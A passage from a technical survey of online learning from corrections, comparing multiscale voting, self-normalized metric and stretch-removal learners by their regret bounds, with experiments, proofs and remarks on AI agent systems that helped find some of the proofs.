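1. For every action on the menu, the learner adds up the weights of the tests that accept it, and it recommends the action with the largest total.
2. After the correction, the learner deletes every test that rejects the agent's action.
3. It doubles the weight of every test that accepts the agent's action but rejects the recommendation.

Suppose the trainee has recommended drug A and the senior doctor has answered "B", and the lists include the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The first vector ranks A higher and the second ranks B higher, and in both cases the worse drug has a gap of 0.06. With a tolerance of 1/16, or 0.0625, both tests accept both drugs, so their weights do not change. With a tolerance of 1/32, each test accepts only the drug its vector ranks higher, so the learner deletes the test for (0.8, 0.6) and doubles the weight of the test for (0.6,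 0.8).

### Counting the large losses

The total weight of the tests starts at 1 and never rises. Let a be the weight of the tests that accept only the recommendation, and b the weight of those that accept only the correction. Tests that accept both actions count equally for both, and the recommendation won the vote, so a is at least b. The doubling adds b to the total, and the deletions remove at least a.

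At every scale, at least one test is never eliminated. Some vector on the list is within ε_j of w*. The correction has gap zero under w*, so its gap under this vector is at most ε_j, and the vector's test accepts every correction. If the test also accepts the recommendation, the recommendation's gap under w* is at most 2ε_j = 2^(−j). So in any round where that gap is larger, the test rejects the recommendation and the test's weight doubles.

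After M such rounds, the test's weight is at least 2ᴹ times its starting weight, which was at least 2^(−j)/(3/ε_j)ᵈ. Since no test can weigh more than 1,

M ≤ d log₂(3/ε_j) + j = d(j + 1 + log₂ 3) + j.

A gap above 2^(−j) means a loss above 2^(1−j), so the number of ε-mistakes is at most of order d log(1/ε). With ten attributes, at most 80 recommendations lose more than 0.1, no matter how long the run is. The centroid method has the same limit if the agent reports every loss above 0.1, but the vote achieves it without reports.

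Adding up the losses gives the regret bound. The total gap is again the area under the curve of these counts. For gaps between 2^(−j) and twice that size, the count is at most the bound on M for scale j, and the interval has width 2^(−j). The total gap is therefore at most the sum over all scales of

2^(−j) · [d(j + 1 + log₂ 3) + j].

The numbers 2^(−j) add up to 1 and the numbers j · 2^(−j) add up to 2, so the sum is d(3 + log₂ 3) + 2. Doubling this to convert gaps into losses gives

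R_T ≤ 9.2d + 4,

or about 96 for ten attributes. This holds for finite menus, and infinite menus add at most 2.

With a single tolerance ε, the regret bound would still grow with T. The same argument allows about d log₂(3/ε) rounds with a gap above 2ε, but every other round may have a gap of up to 2ε, which adds up to 2εT over the run. The best choice of ε is about d/T, which again gives a total of order d log T. With many scales, the long lists for the finest tolerances matter only for the smallest losses. Running a separate learner for each scale would not work, because the learners could recommend different actions, and the proof that the total weight never rises requires the recommended action to win the combined vote.

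Dewasurendra's proof uses linearity only to count the vectors on each list, so it also works for non-linear objectives, including neural networks of limited size. For a network with p weights, the total loss is at most p times a factor that depends on the network's depth and the size of its weights. Dewasurendra does not present the vote as a practical way to train networks.

### Two experiments

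Dewasurendra first tested the vote against an adversary in two dimensions. The hidden objective was a unit vector, and each menu offered two opposite actions. In every round, the adversary searched a fixed set of menus close to the points where the agent's choice changes, and chose the one on which the learner would lose the most. The experiment ran for 512 rounds with each of 12 hidden vectors and nine scales, which required 6,427 tests. In units where a single round loses at most 1, the average total loss was 2.07 and the largest was 2.54. The proven upper bound is 7.67.

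Learners with a single tolerance did much worse when the tolerance was coarse. Their average total loss was 89 with a tolerance of 1/4 and 21 with 1/32. But the best single tolerance for each hidden vector, chosen after the run, gave an average of 2.00. So over 512 rounds, the vote did about as well as a well-chosen single tolerance, with the practical advantage that nobody had to choose a tolerance.

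The other experiment used MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings that 943 users gave to 1,682 films. Dewasurendra fitted a model in which each film has a general popularity and two other attributes, and each user has a weight for each of those two attributes. For the ten users with the most ratings, the learner knew the whole model except the direction of the user's weight vector. Each of the 256 rounds offered ten films that the user had rated, and the correction was the film the user had rated highest. Ratings do not always agree with a fitted model, so this film was often not the best one under the hidden weights. Dewasurendra therefore used a version of the vote that tolerates such errors.

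The table shows the total loss under the fitted model, again in units where a round loses at most 1.

| Method | Mean over ten users | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Multiscale vote | 3.53 | 2.90 |
| Proper learner with gradient-type steps | 7.74 | 5.49 |
| Always taking the user's highest-rated film | 14.82 | 13.78 |

The vote did better than the proper learner for seven of the ten users, and better than the users' own ratings for all ten. The second result does not show that the vote matched the users' tastes better than their ratings did, because the fitted model defined the correct answer and Dewasurendra did not test how well that model predicts ratings left out of the fitting. The loss of 14.82 only measures how far the ratings depart from the model. The menus were also less varied than a random sample of films, because people tend to rate films already recommended to them.

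### Why the vote is impractical

The MovieLens experiment needed 4,810 tests per user and took 1.62 seconds of computing time for all ten users, including the proper learner. It was fast because the only unknown was the angle of the weight vector. With one unknown, the number of tests grows in proportion to T, and a run with K actions per menu takes on the order of KT² operations.

With d hidden weights, the number of tests grows like Tᵈ. A learner that knows T can stop at scale log₂ T, because losses smaller than about 1/T add up to at most a constant over T rounds. The finest tolerance is then about 1/(2T), and the list for that scale may need about (6T)ᵈ vectors. For ten attributes and a thousand rounds, the learner would have to update the weights of almost 10³⁸ vectors after each correction.

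Large menus are also difficult to search. A map service cannot use a shortest-path computation to find the route that wins the vote, because the total weight of the tests that accept a route is not a linear function of the route's attributes.

The learner is also improper, because the action that wins the vote may not be the best one under any single vector of weights.

### A metric that grows faster

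Cai and colleagues returned to proper learners and the cutting-plane game. In round t, the learner names an estimate p_t, receives a unit vector v_t, and loses r_t = ⟨w* − p_t, v_t⟩ ≥ 0.

Like the online Newton step, their learner keeps a metric H_t and takes shorter steps in directions it has already explored. It starts from p_1 = 0 and H_1 = I, and after each answer it computes

s_t = √(v_tᵀH_t⁻¹v_t),

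H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ/s_t) v_t v_tᵀ,

p_{t+1} = p_t + αH_{t+1}⁻¹v_t.

The constants are α = 1/(2√3 · d) and τ = 1/(6d). The number s_t measures how new the direction v_t is. It equals 1 if the learner has never explored that direction and falls towards zero as the metric grows in that direction.

The new feature is the division by s_t, which Cai and colleagues call self-normalization. It makes the metric grow faster in the directions the learner has explored most, instead of growing by the same amount each time the learner receives the same direction.

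The effect is easiest to see with one attribute, where the metric is a single number h_t and s_t² is 1/h_t. The regret bound depends on the sum of the s_t². If each round adds τ to h_t, then h_t grows in proportion to t, so s_t² shrinks like 1/t and the sum grows like log T. With self-normalization, each round adds τ√h_t instead. Then √h_t grows by about τ/2 per round, so h_t grows like t², s_t² shrinks like 1/t², and the sum stays bounded as T grows.

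For τ = 1/6, the sum without self-normalization is about 73 after a million rounds, and each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 14. With self-normalization, the sum never exceeds about 13.

### The distance to the hidden objective

As for the online Newton step, the proof follows the squared distance from the estimate to w* in the current metric:

D_t² = (p_t − w*)ᵀH_t(p_t − w*).

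Expanding the square after the step gives

D_{t+1}² = D_t² + (τ/s_t)r_t² − 2αr_t + α²v_tᵀH_{t+1}⁻¹v_t.

The term (τ/s_t)r_t² comes from the growth of the metric, which makes the remaining distance count for more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r_t is at most D_t s_t, so this term is at most τD_t r_t. As long as τD_t ≤ α, it cancels at most half of the reduction 2αr_t. The last term is at most α²s_t², because H_{t+1} is at least as large as H_t in every direction. Therefore

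D_{t+1}² ≤ D_t² − αr_t + α²s_t².

A large loss thus brings the estimate much closer to w*. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and is never negative, so adding up all the rounds gives

α(r_1 + … + r_T) ≤ 1 + α²(s_1² + … + s_T²).

What remains is to show that the sum on the right does not grow with T when there is more than one attribute.

### A budget that runs out

The earlier Newton-type proofs bounded a similar sum by the logarithm of the metric's determinant. That bound does not help here, because the determinant can grow without limit. Even with one attribute, where the sum of the s_t² is finite, the logarithm of h_t grows like log T.

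Cai and colleagues instead use tr(H_t^(−1/2)), the sum of 1/√λ over the eigenvalues λ of the metric. All d eigenvalues start at 1, so the trace starts at d. It falls as the metric grows but stays positive, so its total decrease is less than d. If every round lowers the trace by at least a fixed multiple of s_t², then the sum of the s_t² is finite.

With one attribute, the budget is 1/√h_t. Since √h_t grows by about τ/2 per round, the budget falls by about (τ/2)/h_t, which is (τ/2)s_t². For d attributes, Cai and colleagues prove in three steps that each round uses up at least (τ/4)s_t² of the budget.

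The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after an update like this one, shows that

H_t⁻¹ − H_{t+1}⁻¹ = c · H_t⁻¹v_t v_tᵀH_t⁻¹, where c = τ/(s_t + τs_t²).

The budget is the trace of the square root of H_t⁻¹. The square root is a concave function, so its graph lies below its tangents. Klein's inequality extends this fact to traces of matrices, and here it implies that the budget falls by at least

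(c/2) · v_tᵀH_t^(−3/2)v_t.

Finally, because v_t has length one and x^(3/2) is a convex function of x, the factor v_tᵀH_t^(−3/2)v_t is at least (v_tᵀH_t⁻¹v_t)^(3/2), which is s_t³. The budget therefore falls by at least

cs_t³/2 = τs_t²/(2(1 + τs_t)) ≥ (τ/4)s_t²,

where the last step holds because neither τ nor s_t exceeds 1. Since the total fall cannot exceed d,

s_1² + … + s_T² ≤ 4d/τ = 24d²

for every T.

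The proof so far has assumed that τD_t ≤ α. With the chosen constants, this means that D_t must not exceed √3. The squared distance starts at no more than 1, and all the increases together add at most α² · 24d² = 2, so it never exceeds 3 and the assumption holds in every round. The right-hand side of the earlier inequality is then also at most 3, so the total loss in the game is at most

3/α = 6√3 · d ≈ 10.4d.

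Regret in the recommendation problem is at most twice this, or about 20.8d.

For ten attributes, the regret bound is about 208. The second-order perceptron's bound is smaller for up to about 125,000 rounds and larger after that. With a hundred attributes, the perceptron's bound stays smaller for up to about 2.4 million rounds.

Each round takes one optimization over the menu and on the order of d² operations to update the estimate and the inverse of the metric. This work does not depend on T. The learner needs no projection, because the bound on D_t keeps the estimate within √3 of w*.

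The vote still has the smaller known upper limit on the number of ε-mistakes, on the order of d log(1/ε). The metric learner's regret bound allows up to 20.8d/ε.

| | Multiscale vote | Self-normalized metric |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 9.2d + 4 | 20.8d |
| Regret bound for d = 10 | 96 | 208 |
| Limit on losses above 0.1 for d = 10 | 80 | 2,078 |
| Work per round | about Tᵈ tests | d² operations and one optimization |
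| Provides an estimate of w* | no | yes |

Both regret bounds exceed the known lower bound by a factor of order √d. Gupta and colleagues later traced the metric learner's extra factor to the metric never shrinking, which forces the learner to increase it cautiously.

### When few dimensions matter

The small constants make the learner slow to start. Suppose only the first of a hundred attributes matters, with w* = (1, 0, …, 0), and the adversary answers every query with this same vector. No step is longer than α, about 0.003, so the estimate needs at least 173 rounds to get halfway to w*. The learner loses at least 1/2 in each of these rounds, or at least 86 in total.

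If the learner knew that all the answers would lie in a space of k dimensions, it could use k in place of d in both constants, which would shrink the bound. Cai and colleagues show that the learner can find a suitable value as it goes. It starts by guessing one dimension. Whenever the directions it has received since the last restart span as many dimensions as it guessed, it doubles the guess, up to d, and restarts from p = 0 and H = I.

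The regret of this version is at most 84k. If drugs have a hundred attributes but the drugs on offer differ in only five, the bound is 420 instead of about 2,080. When all the attributes matter, the restarts can triple the bound.

### Minimizing a function from directions alone

The same learner can minimize a convex function using only the direction of the gradient at each point it tries. The minimum always lies on the downhill side of the current point, so the downhill direction is a valid answer in the cutting-plane game. If the function's slope is at most L and its minimum lies in the unit ball, the gaps between the function's values at the points tried and its minimum value add up to at most 11dL, even over an endless run.

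The average excess after T steps is therefore at most 11dL/T. For ordinary gradient descent it is of order L/√T, which is larger once T is well above d². Classic cutting-plane methods need far fewer steps to find one good point, but they have to compare function values to identify it.

### Cogentic

Cogentic, a system of AI agents for mathematical discovery that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, found the main result of Cai and colleagues' paper. Seven of the paper's ten authors built Cogentic. The other three proposed the problem, and two of them, Guruganesh and Paes Leme, co-wrote the 2021 paper that left it open. According to Cai and colleagues, people supplied only the initial prompt, which asked for a full proof. The authors then verified the proof, related it to earlier work and extended its applications. Dewasurendra reports using language models to help check proofs and edit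 the text.

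## The optimal dependence on dimension, September and October 2026

By mid-September 2026, two learners had regret of order d for every horizon, but the lower bound was √d. With 100 attributes (d = 100), the lower bound was 10 and the smaller of the two upper bounds was about 920. Later that month, Sakaue found a randomized learner with expected regret of order √d, but it is far too slow to run. In October, Gupta and colleagues reached the same order with a fast, proper learner that sometimes undoes its earlier changes to the metric.

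### Matrices in place of lists

The August vote has regret of order d because of the lengths of its lists. The list at scale j adds 2^(−j) times the logarithm of its length to the regret bound. Even the shortest list can have 12ᵈ vectors, and the logarithm of 12ᵈ is proportional to d.

Sakaue replaces the lists with matrices that act on polynomials. At each scale k = 0, 1, 2, …, the learner uses polynomials in d variables of degree at most m_k = 2 · 4ᵏ + 2. The hidden objective corresponds to a unit vector φ_k in the space of these polynomials, whose entries are scaled products of its weights, such as w₁²w₃. The learner does not know φ_k, which appears only in the proof.

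For any two actions x and y, the learner can compute a comparison matrix B_k(x, y) from the actions alone. If the first coordinate axis points from x to y, the matrix swaps each polynomial term that contains the first variable once with the matching term that contains it twice. It sends all other terms to zero, and the learner multiplies the result by half the distance between x and y. Reversing the order of x and y changes the sign of the matrix.

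Let h be half the distance between the actions, and let r be the value of y minus the value of x under w*, divided by their distance. Up to a factor between 1/2 and 2,

φ_kᵀB_k(x, y)φ_k = h · √2 (2ᵏr)³ e^(−(2ᵏr)²).

This number is positive exactly when y is better than x. It is largest when r is about 1.2/2ᵏ and close to zero when r is much larger or smaller, so each scale responds to differences of one size. The sum over the scales, with weights 2^(−k), is within constant factors of the difference in value, apart from a small error from stopping at a finite scale. For drugs A and B, h is 0.42 and r is 0.14. Scale 3 contributes the most, and the total is about 0.06, or half the loss of 0.12, if we ignore the factor between 1/2 and 2.

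### A recommendation that no action beats

The learner keeps a symmetric score matrix W_k for each scale, starting from zero. It converts this to ρ_k = e^(W_k)/tr(e^(W_k)), which is the matrix version of a set of weights that add up to one. In round t, it uses the scales up to about 2 log₂(t + 1). For a menu of actions x_1, …, x_n, it computes

C_ij = sum over k of 2^(−k) tr(ρ_k B_k(x_i, x_j)).

The entry C_ij estimates how much better x_j is than x_i. These estimates can be circular, as in rock–paper–scissors, so there may be no single action that comes out best. The learner therefore recommends a random action, with probabilities p_i that satisfy

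p_1C_1j + … + p_nC_nj ≤ 0 for every j.

According to the current estimates, then, no action on the menu beats the recommendation on average. Because C_ji = −C_ij, the minimax theorem for games guarantees that such probabilities exist, and a linear program finds them. If the first of three actions beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, all by equal amounts, each can have probability 1/3.

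After seeing the correction y, the learner adds

p_1(ηB_k(x_1, y) − η²B_k(x_1, y)²) + … + p_n(ηB_k(x_n, y) − η²B_k(x_n, y)²)

to W_k at every active scale, with η = 1/512.

The proof compares ln tr(e^(W_k)) with φ_kᵀW_kφ_k at each scale. The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and at the start it is larger by the logarithm of the matrix's size. The condition on the probabilities also covers the correction, so the update cannot increase the weighted sum of the first quantities. But it increases the weighted sum of the second quantities by at least 2^(−15) times the expected loss, apart from the small error. The total expected loss is therefore at most 2¹⁵ times the weighted sum of the logarithms of the sizes, plus a constant.

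### Why the scales add up to √d

The matrix at scale k has one row for each polynomial term of degree at most m_k. At coarse scales, m_k is much smaller than d, and the logarithm of the number of terms is about m_k times a logarithmic factor, so it does not yet grow in proportion to d. At fine scales, this logarithm is about d times a logarithmic factor and rises slowly from one scale to the next, while the weight 2^(−k) halves.

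The weighted logarithm is largest where m_k is about d, which happens when 2ᵏ is about √d. The logarithm there is of order d and the weight is about 1/√d, so their product is of order √d. The products shrink geometrically on both sides of this scale, so their sum is also of order √d. The table shows the sizes for a hundred attributes.

| Scale k | Highest degree | Logarithm of the size | Weighted by 2^(−k) |
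|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 15 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 31 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 34 | 73 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 130 | 155 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 514 | 270 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 2,050 | 401 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 8,194 | 538 | 8.4 |

The last column sums to about 119 over all scales. The corresponding sum for the vote's lists is 318 and grows in proportion to d. With only a hundred attributes, the decline towards the coarse scales is still slight.

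Sakaue proves that the sum is at most 36√d. Multiplying by 2¹⁵ and adding the smaller terms gives an expected regret of at most 2²¹√d. Sakaue did not try to optimize the constant. For a hundred attributes the bound is about 21 million, so the trivial bound of 2 per round is better for the first ten million rounds. The September bound of 20.8d is smaller unless there are more than ten billion attributes.

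The computation is also impractical. To handle any menu, the learner first makes a finite list of actions by solving

(32d²(t + 1)² + 1)ᵈ

optimization problems over the menu in round t. With two attributes, that is 263,169 problems in the first round alone. Sakaue proves that every round ends but gives no polynomial bound on the running time, and asks whether a polynomial-time learner can achieve regret of order √d.

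The main result came from extended discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sakaue verified it in the proof-checking language Lean with AI assistance, taking standard theorems as given. The verification covers both the regret bound and the existence of a version that a computer can run.

### Changes to the metric that the learner can undo

Gupta and colleagues answered Sakaue's question by changing the metric learner of Cai and colleagues. The original learner adds to its metric after every answer in the cutting-plane game, and Gupta and colleagues call each addition a stretch. These stretches are all permanent, so the learner has to keep them small.

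In the new method, a stretch lasts only while the query stays near the point where the learner made the stretch. The learner starts from p_1 = 0 with the identity matrix as its metric H, and uses α = 1/(3√d). Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner queries p_t and receives the unit vector v_t.
2. It moves the query in the direction H⁻¹v_t for a time α. If the query reaches the edge of a slab that belongs to an earlier stretch, the learner removes that stretch from H and continues in the new direction H⁻¹v_t.
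3. At the end of the move, the learner names the new point p_{t+1} and computes s_t² = v_tᵀH⁻¹v_t.
4. It adds the stretch γ_t v_tv_tᵀ to H, with γ_t = 1/(8s_t²). The slab of this stretch contains every point p with |⟨p − p_{t+1}, v_t⟩| < 4αs_t².

A slab is the region between two parallel planes. The slab does not restrict where w* can be, so the learner never rules out any candidate objective.

### Stalling without removal

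These stretches are much larger than the ones in the September method, and the learner would stall if it never removed them. In the earlier example, only the first of a hundred attributes matters and the adversary answers every query with w* itself. Each stretch multiplies the metric in this direction by 9/8. The first step has length α and every later step is 8/9 as long as the one before, so all the steps together cover less than 9α, which is 0.3. The query never gets near w*, and the learner loses at least 0.7 in every round.

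With removal, the learner removes the first stretch in round 7, when the query has moved 4α beyond the point where the learner made that stretch. From then on, the learner removes old stretches about as fast as it adds new ones, and each step is about α/2 long. The query reaches w* after about 60 rounds, with a total loss of about 30. The learner of Cai and colleagues has a total loss of at least 86 in this example.

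### The life of a stretch

The proof again follows D², the squared distance from the query to w* in the current metric, which is at most 1 at the start. Let r_t be the loss ⟨w* − p_t, v_t⟩ in round t. Three kinds of event change D²:

- The move in round t changes it by at most −2αr_t + α²s_t², not counting removals.
- Adding stretch t increases it by γ_t⟨w* − p_{t+1}, v_t⟩².
- Removing stretch t at a point q_t reduces it by γ_t⟨w* − q_t, v_t⟩².

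Gupta and colleagues combine the increase and the later reduction. Let ξ be how far the query moved along v_t in round t, and let Δ be how far it moved along v_t from p_{t+1} to q_t. The increase minus the reduction is

γ_t[(r_t − ξ)² − (r_t − ξ − Δ)²] = γ_t[2Δr_t − Δ(Δ + 2ξ)].

The square of the loss cancels. In the September proof a squared loss remained, and controlling it required small stretches.

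The learner removes a stretch exactly at the edge of its slab, so |Δ| = 4αs_t². Since γ_t · 4αs_t² = α/2, the term 2γ_tΔr_t is at most αr_t, which is half of the reduction 2αr_t from the move. The distance ξ is between 0 and αs_t², so

γ_tΔ(Δ + 2ξ) ≥ (α/2)(4αs_t² − 2αs_t²) = α²s_t².

This cancels the move's other term, α²s_t², so a removed stretch and the move just before it together reduce D² by at least αr_t over the stretch's lifetime.

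The remaining stretches are those still in the metric after round T. If we treat each of them as removed at the final query, the reduction is still at least αr_t, except for an extra term of at most (9/8)α²s_t². We still need to bound the sum of s_t² over these stretches.

### A smaller budget

Let H̄ be the metric built only from the surviving stretches, added in the order the learner made them. The proof uses tr(H̄⁻¹), the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of H̄. This trace starts at d and falls with every added stretch, but always stays positive.

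With one attribute, each surviving stretch makes H̄ at least 9/8 times as large. The values of s_t² are therefore at most 1, 8/9, (8/9)² and so on, which add up to at most 9. For d attributes, the Sherman–Morrison formula shows that each surviving stretch lowers the trace by at least s_t²/9, so the sum of s_t² over the survivors is at most 9d. Adding up all the rounds gives

α(r_1 + … + r_T) ≤ 1 + (9/8)α² · 9d = 17/8,

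because α²d = 1/9. The total loss in the game is at most (51/8)√d, and regret is at most twice that:

R_T ≤ 12.75√d.

For a hundred attributes, this is 127.5, about 13 times the lower bound.

The September proof bounded the sum of s_t² over all rounds by 24d², while the survivors now contribute at most 9d. In both proofs, the total loss is at most a constant divided by α plus α times such a sum. The best α is of order one over the square root of the sum, so it rises from order 1/d to order 1/√d, and the bound on the total loss falls by the same factor of √d.

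The proof requires the learner to remove each stretch exactly at the slab's edge. Removing it earlier might make the reduction too small to offset the move, and removing it later could make the term 2γ_tΔr_t too large. A learner that took one long step and checked the slabs afterwards could overshoot an edge by an arbitrarily large factor, so the learner has to stop at each edge on the way.

Computers round numbers, so Gupta and colleagues also give a version with smaller stretches and wider slabs, in which the learner may remove a stretch anywhere in the outer half of its slab. The learner's regret in this version is at most 42√d.

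### Work per round

The learner is deterministic and doesn't need to know T. Each round takes one optimization over the menu, plus work that depends on the number of stretches in the metric. In the basic version, every earlier round may have added a stretch. Over T rounds, the average work per round is of order d² + Td, or about 10⁸ operations for a hundred attributes and a million rounds.

The learner can avoid most of this work by skipping the new stretch in any round where s_t² is at most 1/(t + 1)⁴. The metric then contains at most about 53,000 stretches after a million rounds, and the average work falls to order d² log T, or roughly 10⁵ operations. The regret bound rises by less than 1 per cent.

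Cai and colleagues' learner uses computation per round that is polynomial in d and does not depend on T. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a learner with such per-round computation can also have regret of order √d.

The newest result does not settle this. In November, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) extended the removal of stretches to online learning with general convex losses, but the work per round still grows with T. The paper improves the dependence on d for some sets of objectives. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and any two actions on a menu are at most a constant distance apart, regret is at most of order log(d + 1) instead of √d. In general, the bound depends on how far the set of possible objectives extends in a random direction, which is of order √d for the unit ball and log(d + 1) for this smaller set.

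### Colosseum

Colosseum, an automated system of AI agents, used Google's Gemini 4 model to find the complete proof of the 12.75√d bound. Gupta and colleagues checked the proof and edited it for clarity. They report that all the results in their paper have passed verification in Lean. Three of the paper's six authors helped build Colosseum.

Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Stellar Colosseum*. It generates many candidate proofs or ideas in parallel, then tries to refute each one with targeted attacks. It merges the candidates with their critiques in several stages, each time combining overlapping random samples of the earlier results, until a single document remains. The design does not depend on a particular language model. In earlier tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system solved several open problems from published papers. With that model and Gemini 3.7 Flash,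 it scored 71 per cent on TCS-Bench, a set of theorems to prove, taken from papers at leading theoretical computer science conferences.

### All the bounds together

The first table covers learners for arbitrary menus. Its last column gives the regret bound for a hundred attributes and a million rounds under unit-ball scaling, where the constants are known. The work column omits the single optimization over the menu that every proper learner needs.

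| Method | Order of regret | Grows with T | Proper | Work per round | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (2012) and gradient descent (2018) | √T | yes | yes | d | 2,000 |
| Ellipsoidal cones (2021) | d⁴ log T | yes | yes | polynomial in d and T | – |
| Centroid of the padded set (2021) | d log T | yes | yes | d⁵T³ | 37,600 |
| Centre of John's ellipsoid (2021) | exp(O(d log d)) | no | yes | polynomial in d and T | – |
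| Online Newton step (January 2025) | d log T | yes | yes | d³ | 3,700 |
| Second-order perceptron (March 2026) | d log T | yes | yes | d² | 1,900 |
| Multiscale vote (August 2026) | d | no | no | about Tᵈ tests | 923 |
| Self-normalized metric (September 2026) | d | no | yes | d² | 2,078 |
| Multiscale matrix weights (September 2026) | √d | no | no | (dT)^O(d) optimizations | 21 million |
| Metric with removal (October 2026) | √d | no | yes | d² log T on average | 128 |
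| Lower bound | √d | no | – | – | 10 |

The lower bound and the bounds for the matrix weights are for expected regret. With a hundred attributes, gradient descent tuned to the number of rounds has a smaller bound than the October learner up to about 4,000 rounds. After that, the October learner has the smallest bound.

The second table covers results that need an extra assumption. All of these learners are proper.

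| Assumption | Order of regret | Grows with T | Work per round | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports every loss above 1/T (2017) | d² log T | yes | d² | 614,000 |
| Non-negative weights that add up to one (2017) | √(T log d) | yes | d | 8,600 |
| Same weights, with removal of stretches (November 2026) | log(d + 1) | no | grows with T | – |
| Value gap of at least Δ times the distance (January 2025) | 1/Δ | no | d | 2,560 for Δ = 0.1 |
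| M-convex menus (February 2026) | d log d | no | d⁶ log d log T | 1,590 |
| Random menus (May 2026) | d log T | yes | refits to all past choices | 2,040 |
| Integer menus with a unique best action (September 2026) | d²M log(2M) | no | d³ | – |

The figure for M-convex menus assumes that the loss in each round is at most 2, and the figure for random menus refers to expected regret. In the last row, M measures the range of the attributes.

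### The vote still has fewer ε-mistakes

The learner with the smallest regret bound does not have the best guarantee on ε-mistakes. Gupta and colleagues do not bound these separately, so the only limit for their learner is its regret bound divided by ε. With a regret bound of 13√d, a hundred attributes and ε = 1/64, that limit is about 8,300 recommendations that each lose more than ε. In the same case, the bound Dewasurendra proved for the vote is 965. The next table uses the slightly sharper regret bound of 12.75√d.

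| Tolerance ε | Limit for the vote | Limit from the October regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359 | 127 |
| 1/4 | 561 | 510 |
| 1/16 | 763 | 2,040 |
| 1/64 | 965 | 8,160 |
| 1/1,024 | 1,369 | 130,560 |

Each time ε becomes four times smaller, the limit for the vote rises by about 200, while the limit for the October learner quadruples. The vote has the better guarantee for losses below about 1/4, and the October learner has the better one for larger losses. These are upper limits, so the October learner may make far fewer small mistakes than the table allows. In the example where one attribute matters, it reaches w* after about 60 rounds if the adversary keeps giving the same answer until then. If the later rounds cause no loss, it makes only about 60 ε-mistakes, however small ε is.

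## Agents who do not always choose their best action

A tired senior doctor may name the second-best treatment, and a clerk may record the wrong one. The correction is then no longer the best action on the menu, and there are two ways to score the learner. The regret against the agent's actual choices adds up how much better those choices were than the recommendations, measured by w*. The regret against the best actions compares the recommendations with the best that each menu offered. The two differ by D_T, the total value that the agent gave up by choosing inferior actions:

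regret against the best actions = regret against the actual choices + D_T.

The regret against the actual choices can be negative, because the learner may choose better actions than the agent. In Dewasurendra's MovieLens experiment, for example, the vote's regret against the users' actual choices averaged about −11.3.

### An agent who only improves on the recommendation

The half-space inequality, ⟨w*, x_t − x̂_t⟩ ≥ 0, holds whenever the agent's choice is at least as good as the recommendation, even if it is not the best action. Cai and colleagues point out that their proof therefore also works for an agent who never optimizes, and the same is true of the proof by Gupta and colleagues. The bounds of 20.8d and 12.75√d then apply to the regret measured against the agent's actual choices.

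Suppose the menu contains drugs A, B and F, which are worth 0.62, 0.74 and 0.72 to the senior doctor. The trainee proposes A and the doctor answers F, overlooking B. The answer still gives a valid half-space, because F is better than A. The round adds 0.10 to the regret against the actual choices and 0.12 to the regret against the best actions.

This guarantee is weak if the agent is too deferential. A doctor who approves every proposal satisfies the condition, and the trainee's regret against the doctor's choices is zero. But the trainee learns nothing and can lose 0.12 per patient indefinitely. Coactive learning excludes such a doctor by requiring the agent to deliver a fixed share of the possible improvement.

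The condition also becomes harder to meet as the learner improves. For example, once the trainee recommends B, a doctor who answers "F" has chosen a worse action than the one recommended.

### Choices that fall short by a total of D_T

After such an answer, w* may lie outside the half-space, and the round's term in the symmetrized regret may be negative. The term can fall below zero by at most the value the agent gave up in that round, so the negative terms add up to at most D_T in size.

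Sakaue and colleagues used this in 2025 to bound the regret against the actual choices by order

d log T + √(D_T · d log T).

The learner uses MetaGrad, which runs online Newton steps with about log T different learning rates in parallel and averages the resulting estimates. It needs several rates because the best one depends on D_T, which is unknown.

CoRectron, the second-order perceptron of March 2026, achieves the same order with a single copy, and its proof shows where the square root comes from. Let R be the regret against the actual choices, ℓ_t the term for round t, and L = d ln(1 + T/d). The proof for perfect choices used the inequality

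R² ≤ (4 + ℓ_1² + … + ℓ_T²)L,

which holds whatever the agent does. Under unit-ball scaling, no ℓ_t is larger than 2 in absolute value, so the squares add up to at most twice the sum of the absolute values. That sum is at most R + 2D_T, because the negative terms have a total size of at most D_T. Therefore

R² ≤ (4 + 2R + 4D_T)L, which implies R ≤ 2L + 2√((1 + D_T)L).

If a senior doctor weighs a hundred attributes, sees a million patients, and in 5 per cent of cases chooses an action 0.2 worse than the best one, then D_T, the sum of these losses, is 10,000. CoRectron's bound is about 7,900, compared with about 1,900 if the doctor always chose the best action. If the doctor keeps making mistakes at this rate, D_T grows in proportion to T, but the bound grows only like √(T log T), so the learner's average loss against the doctor's actual choices still shrinks to zero.

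### A vote that forgives

Dewasurendra's original vote can delete the tests closest to w* after a single bad choice by the agent. The soft version instead multiplies a test's weight by 1 − γ if the test rejects the agent's action, and by 1 + γ if it rejects the recommendation, for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. If it rejects both, both factors apply. The total weight still never rises, because the recommendation won the vote.

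At each scale, some test is based on a vector close to w*. This test loses weight only in rounds where the agent's shortfall is large compared with the test's tolerance, and it gains weight whenever the recommendation is bad enough. Dewasurendra counts these gains and losses at every scale and shows that the regret against the best actions is at most

6 · ln(1/(1 − γ))/ln(1 + γ) · D_T

plus a term of order d. With γ = 1/4, as in the MovieLens experiment, the coefficient of D_T is about 7.7. For the doctor with a total shortfall of 10,000, this part of the bound alone is 77,000.

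A version with more closely spaced scales and more tolerant tests lowers the coefficient to 1 + η for any η between 0 and 1. The other term then grows to order (d/η) log(1/η), so reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it about twenty times larger. Like the original vote, the soft version is too slow to run with more than a few attributes.

### Mixing bold and cautious learners

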